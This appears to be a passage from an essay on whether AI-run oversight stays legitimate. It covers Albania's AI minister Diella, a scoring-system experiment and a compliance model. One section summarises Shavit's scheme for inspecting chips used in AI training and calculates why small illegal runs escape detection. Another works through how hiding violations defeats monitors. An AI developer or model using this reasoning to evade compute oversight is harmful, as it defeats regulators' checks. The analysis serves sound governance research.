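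The opposition resisted the appointment at once. Diella's speech to parliament on 18 September included the line "I may not be human, but I am constitutional", DW reports. Opposition members banged on their tables, and the session ended after 25 minutes. They then boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament, according to Fortune (2025). The vote covered the whole programme, so it doesn't measure support for Diella. Rama later announced 83 AI assistants for members of the governing Socialist Party. McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* (2025) describes the assistants as Diella's digital "children". These links to one party may make it harder for opponents to regard Diella as neutral.

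More than a year later, Diella does not seem to decide any tenders, the competitions in which firms bid for contracts. It instead helps people apply for government services online, according to *Albania created “Diella” to fight corruption*, a summary of a New York Times report. The same article cites German analysts who credited the AI ministry with making tender decisions more efficient and impartial. Their view is hard to reconcile with later reports, such as IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation*, which noted in August 2026 that the government had not fully set out how Diella would oversee tenders.

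In November 2026 Rama presented a new system of centralised purchasing in which AI will analyse risk, according to Koha Jonë's *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026). Abc News reports that AI will enter procurement that same autumn, but the government's Media and Information Agency gives the target as autumn of the following year. Rama also announced a second avatar, Gjoni, to handle procurement procedures. But he said, in remarks published by Gazeta Shqip, that humans will still make the decisions and that losing bidders will be able to check the records by hand.

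Rama hopes these checks will convince people that the losing bidders deserved to lose. Brockner and Wiesenfeld's review suggests that losing bidders are the right group to worry about, because procedure matters most to people who get a bad outcome. But the checks will achieve little if a firm that finds a mistake cannot safely appeal. Prosecutors suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew appeals against more than a dozen tenders. AKSHI, the agency that built Diella, ran those tenders.

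Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reported measures against eight people, including AKSHI's director. As of August 2026, prosecutors had charged the director and deputy director with breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation, but had not indicted them. IntelliNews adds that the suspect tenders did not include Diella's development. Even so, a program that scored every bid fairly could not prevent threats against bidders, and people who distrust AKSHI have reason to distrust its software.

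### A scoring system in the laboratory

The Diella case provides no evidence on compliance yet, but an experiment in Munich put people under an automated authority for about 40 minutes. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Legitimacy of Social Scoring Systems*, Loefflad, Chen and Grossklags (2023) divided 148 participants, mostly students, into groups of four who played a game in changing pairs. Both players in a pair received 10 units of money, and the first could send some of it to the second. The experimenters doubled the amount sent, and the second player chose how much to return. The rule was that both players should end up with equal amounts. If the first player sent all 10 units, the second had 30 and was supposed to return 15.

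An automated "institution" started everyone with a score of 1,000 and a grade of A. It deducted points for unfair returns and lowered the grade as the score fell, down to E. Players could not regain lost points. First players could look up their partner's grade before sending anything, so a bad grade could lead them to send less. Some groups saw their scores and how scores became grades, others saw only their own grade, and the rest had no grades, only reminders when someone broke the rule.

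Players in the transparent system rated its procedure at 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.77 in the opaque one, and its legitimacy at 3.78 compared with 3.50. Transparency also made players' views of the procedure depend less on whether they had a good experience. In the opaque system, players who had a good experience thought the procedure much fairer (a standardised coefficient of 0.81), and players who thought it fairer also thought the system more legitimate. In the transparent system, the coefficient for a good experience was 0.19, which was not distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two coefficients is large enough that it is unlikely to be chance, even with only about 50 people in each condition. If this result holds outside the laboratory, an authority that explains its scoring should seem more legitimate to the people it penalises than one that doesn't.

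Transparency may also have a drawback. Loefflad and colleagues asked players how controlled they felt, as a measure of privacy harm, and concluded that transparency increased this harm. But the average scores, 2.90 in the transparent system and 2.74 in the opaque one, did not differ significantly. In the transparent system, players who felt more controlled intended to comply less (−0.35), while in the opaque system the two were almost unrelated (−0.04). The gap between these two figures is smaller than its margin of error, roughly 0.40, so this result needs repeating.

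"Intention to comply" here was the answer to a hypothetical question about how much players would return if they played again. Loefflad (2024), in *Automated Decision-Making Systems for Behavioral Regulation*, summarises a related analysis of actual behaviour, in which transparency helped produce the desired conduct but also increased discrimination against people with low scores. That discrimination could make a scoring system less stable, because a player who has fallen to an E and cannot recover has no grade left to lose by not complying.

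Fair procedure may also matter less in some countries than in others. In Loefflad's preliminary survey of people who use local social credit systems in China, belief in the systems' legitimacy depended mainly on whether they seemed effective and benefited the respondent, and only weakly on fair procedure. Legitimacy of this kind would be weakest after a publicised failure, when the authority needed it most. Users also complied more, but active use is voluntary, so law-abiding people may be more likely to take part.

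### Monitoring companies that train AI

Automated oversight could also apply to AI companies. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to enforce rules on large training runs. Specialised chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Developers would keep records of each run, and inspectors would check that the records matched the snapshots. Regulators would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly gather enough chips to avoid inspection. A government could have AI systems inspect the records and impose the penalties, though the proposal does not require this.

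Suppose that inspectors have a 1% chance of examining any particular chip. The chance that they examine at least one of the n chips in an illegal run is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

The chance of detection is about 10% for a run on 10 chips, 63% for 100 and over 99.9% for 1,000. Small violations are therefore fairly easy to hide, while large ones are almost impossible to hide. If better algorithms let developers train a dangerous model on fewer chips, detection would weaken even though the monitoring still worked perfectly. A company that suspected its rivals of exploiting this would also have a stronger reason to cheat.

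### An illustrative model

A simple model with invented numbers shows how legitimacy could matter for stability without affecting compliance on an ordinary day. Of 100 people, 30 always comply because they think the authority is entitled to obedience. Another 20 comply only when penalties are effective. The other 50 are conditional rule-followers, who comply if at least 45 others have complied.

When penalties work, the first 50 people comply, which is enough to bring in the conditional rule-followers, and compliance reaches 100. If detection then fails, the 20 who feared the penalty stop. The conditional rule-followers still see more than 45 others complying, so they continue, and compliance settles at 80. But if a shock, such as a scandal or a rumour that everyone else is cheating, takes compliance below 45, they stop too, and only 30 people still comply.

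Now suppose that the authority loses some legitimacy, and 10 of the people who always complied begin to comply only under effective penalties.

| Number complying | Before the loss of legitimacy | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties working | 100 | 100 |
| Penalties not working | 80 | 70 |
| Penalties not working, after a shock | 30 | 20 |

Compliance stays the same while detection works, so an authority that watched only its compliance figures would not notice the loss. It would still have less protection. Before the loss, the conditional rule-followers would give up only if more than 35 of the 80 people complying without penalties stopped. Afterwards, they would give up if more than 25 of the 70 stopped.

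Recovery also becomes harder. Before the loss of legitimacy, renewed penalties must deter 15 of the 20 people who respond to them to bring compliance from 30 back to 45. Afterward, compliance starts at 20, and penalties must deter 25 of 30 people. If the 10 disillusioned people instead become defiant and ignore penalties, full enforcement could raise compliance only to 40, which is not enough to bring the conditional rule-followers back.

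The model probably exaggerates the risk of collapse, because it gives all conditional rule-followers the same threshold. In the coins experiment, willingness to follow ChatGPT's rule rose from 43.7% when few others obeyed to 65.9% when nearly everyone did. If it rose evenly in between, compliance would settle at about 57% wherever it started, so no shock could lower it permanently. Compliance among Toronto's drivers did not collapse after the ban. On many of the roads, speeding was no more common than it had been before the cameras arrived.

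### Whether accurate detection makes legitimacy unnecessary

The best argument for ignoring legitimacy rests on the top row of the table. If AI systems can catch nearly every violation and rarely make mistakes, modest penalties will deter almost everyone who cares about money. The authority then doesn't need people to think it is fair, and can spend less on hearings and explanations. AI also makes it practical to check things that officials never had time for, so there would be fewer unwatched places where compliance depends on legitimacy. Software could prevent some violations altogether, for example by stopping a car from exceeding the speed limit.

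The cases support part of this. Cameras reduced speeding without giving drivers a hearing, and Uber drivers took fewer profitable detours than taxi drivers. But both systems were still running when these results were measured, and near-perfect detection may be hard to maintain.

People can weaken oversight by hiding their violations. Suppose breaking a rule is worth 100, the fine is 400 and the chance of detection is 90%. The expected fine is 360, so cheating openly is unprofitable. If a person can spend 60 on hiding the violation and cut the chance of detection to 5%, the expected fine falls to 20. Cheating then has a total expected cost of 80 and a gain of 100. Raising the fine to 1,000 would make this unprofitable, but would also make every mistaken penalty two and a half times as harmful. Someone who thinks the authority is entitled to obedience is unlikely to look for ways to hide violations,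 so legitimacy can keep detection effective as well as encourage compliance where detection fails.

Drivers who brake only for speed cameras already evade detection on a small scale. Companies under AI oversight would have more money to spend on evasion, and could use their own AI to search for violations that the monitor misses. The monitor might improve just as quickly, so near-perfect detection may still be possible, but its accuracy on last year's violations may not hold for next year's.

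Opponents can also abolish a system that detects violations effectively, as Ontario's government did with speed cameras. Better detection may even help them, because it can penalise more voters. Suppose 40 of every 100 voters break a rule each year. An authority that catches 5% of them penalises two, while one that catches 90% penalises 36 unless they change their behaviour. Those who do change may resent having to. A government that doesn't face elections has less to fear from public anger, but it still depends on officials to operate the system and protect the equipment.

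The choice of rule probably matters too, since the phone-detection cameras that survived in New South Wales enforced a rule that few drivers were breaking. AI oversight should be easier to sustain for rules that most people already follow, such as a ban on bribery, than for rules that most people break.

A further objection is that legislators wrote many laws on the assumption that most violations would go unpunished. A fine of 400 with a 25% chance of detection carries an expected penalty of 100. If software catches every violation and the fine stays the same, the expected penalty rises to 400, though no legislator voted for the increase. Rules can also be broader than their purpose. A driver who speeds up briefly to avoid a collision breaks the speed limit, and lawmakers may have relied on the police to ignore such violations. The Dutch childcare debts show how much damage a harsh law can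 do when nobody softens it, although human officials and judges applied that law.

Legislators can answer much of this objection by cutting the fine to 100, setting a tolerance above the speed limit and adding an exception for emergencies. But someone has to judge whether an exception applies, so drivers still need a voice, such as a chance to tell the authority that they swerved to avoid a child.

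Rewriting penalties also does not help if the law itself is wrong. People sometimes learn that a banned practice is harmless by seeing others break the law without causing harm. For example, where the law prohibited gay relationships, gay people would have found it much harder to meet and campaign if the police had detected every violation. A society with near-perfect enforcement would need other ways to learn that its rules were mistaken.

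Finally, when compliance is high, a larger share of the software's flags are false, as in the phone-camera example. Even if only a few false flags led to penalties, opponents could point to each person wrongly punished.

### Whom people blame

How much a mistake harms an agency depends partly on whom people blame for it. If they blame the software, the agency can replace it and keep most of its reputation. If they blame the agency, they may become less willing to follow its other rules, including those that software doesn't enforce. The agency therefore has a motive to let the software take the blame. A Lowy Institute article on Diella quotes an observer who joked about blaming the bot for unpopular decisions.

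Albania has made that excuse harder to use, at least formally. A decree of 19 September 2025 gave Rama responsibility for Diella's "establishment and functioning", according to AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*.

In the benefit-debt and Uber cases, inquiries and regulators blamed people and organisations. Their decisions are weak evidence of whom the public blames, because inquiries and regulators have to hold someone responsible, and a program cannot pay a fine or resign.

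The software in those cases was also fairly simple. It would have been hard to convince anyone that Robodebt's averaging formula made its own decisions. People might put more of the blame on an AI system that interprets evidence and gives reasons, particularly if it has a name and a face. Researchers could test this by showing participants the same wrongful penalty and varying whether a formula, an AI judge or an official imposed it. They could then ask participants to divide the blame, and observe whether participants followed an unrelated rule from the same agency.

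### Which predictions rest on behaviour

The predictions for AI oversight have very different kinds of support:

| Prediction | Main evidence | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance falls soon after detection stops | Toronto's speed cameras | Behaviour outside the laboratory |
| A considerate explanation modestly reduces repeat violations | Queensland's letter and Facebook's extra material on its rules | Behaviour in randomised trials |
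| People follow a cheap, harmless rule from an AI about as often as one from a stranger | The coins experiment | Behaviour in an online experiment |
| A hearing or an appeal makes an AI decision seem fairer or more legitimate | The AI judge and company-decision studies | Survey answers about imaginary cases |
| Transparency makes legitimacy depend less on good outcomes | Loefflad and colleagues | Survey answers after a laboratory game |
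| Conflict over a system can end it even when detection works | Ontario's ban | A single political decision |
| Lost legitimacy reduces compliance when detection weakens | Surveys about the police, and the illustrative model | Mostly correlations and self-reports |

The behavioural evidence is strongest on the effects of detection and penalties while they are in place. The last row matters most for stability and has the weakest support. No case included all three of a measured loss of legitimacy, a failure of detection, and a record of what people did next.

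A government with speed cameras could run the test fairly cheaply by sending a letter like Queensland's to a randomly chosen half of the drivers it fined, and surveying both halves to see whether the letter raised legitimacy. It would then announce that the cameras at some sites had stopped issuing fines, but keep recording speeds and number plates there. If legitimacy replaces deterrence when detection fails, the letter should reduce speeding more at those sites than at sites where the cameras still issue fines.
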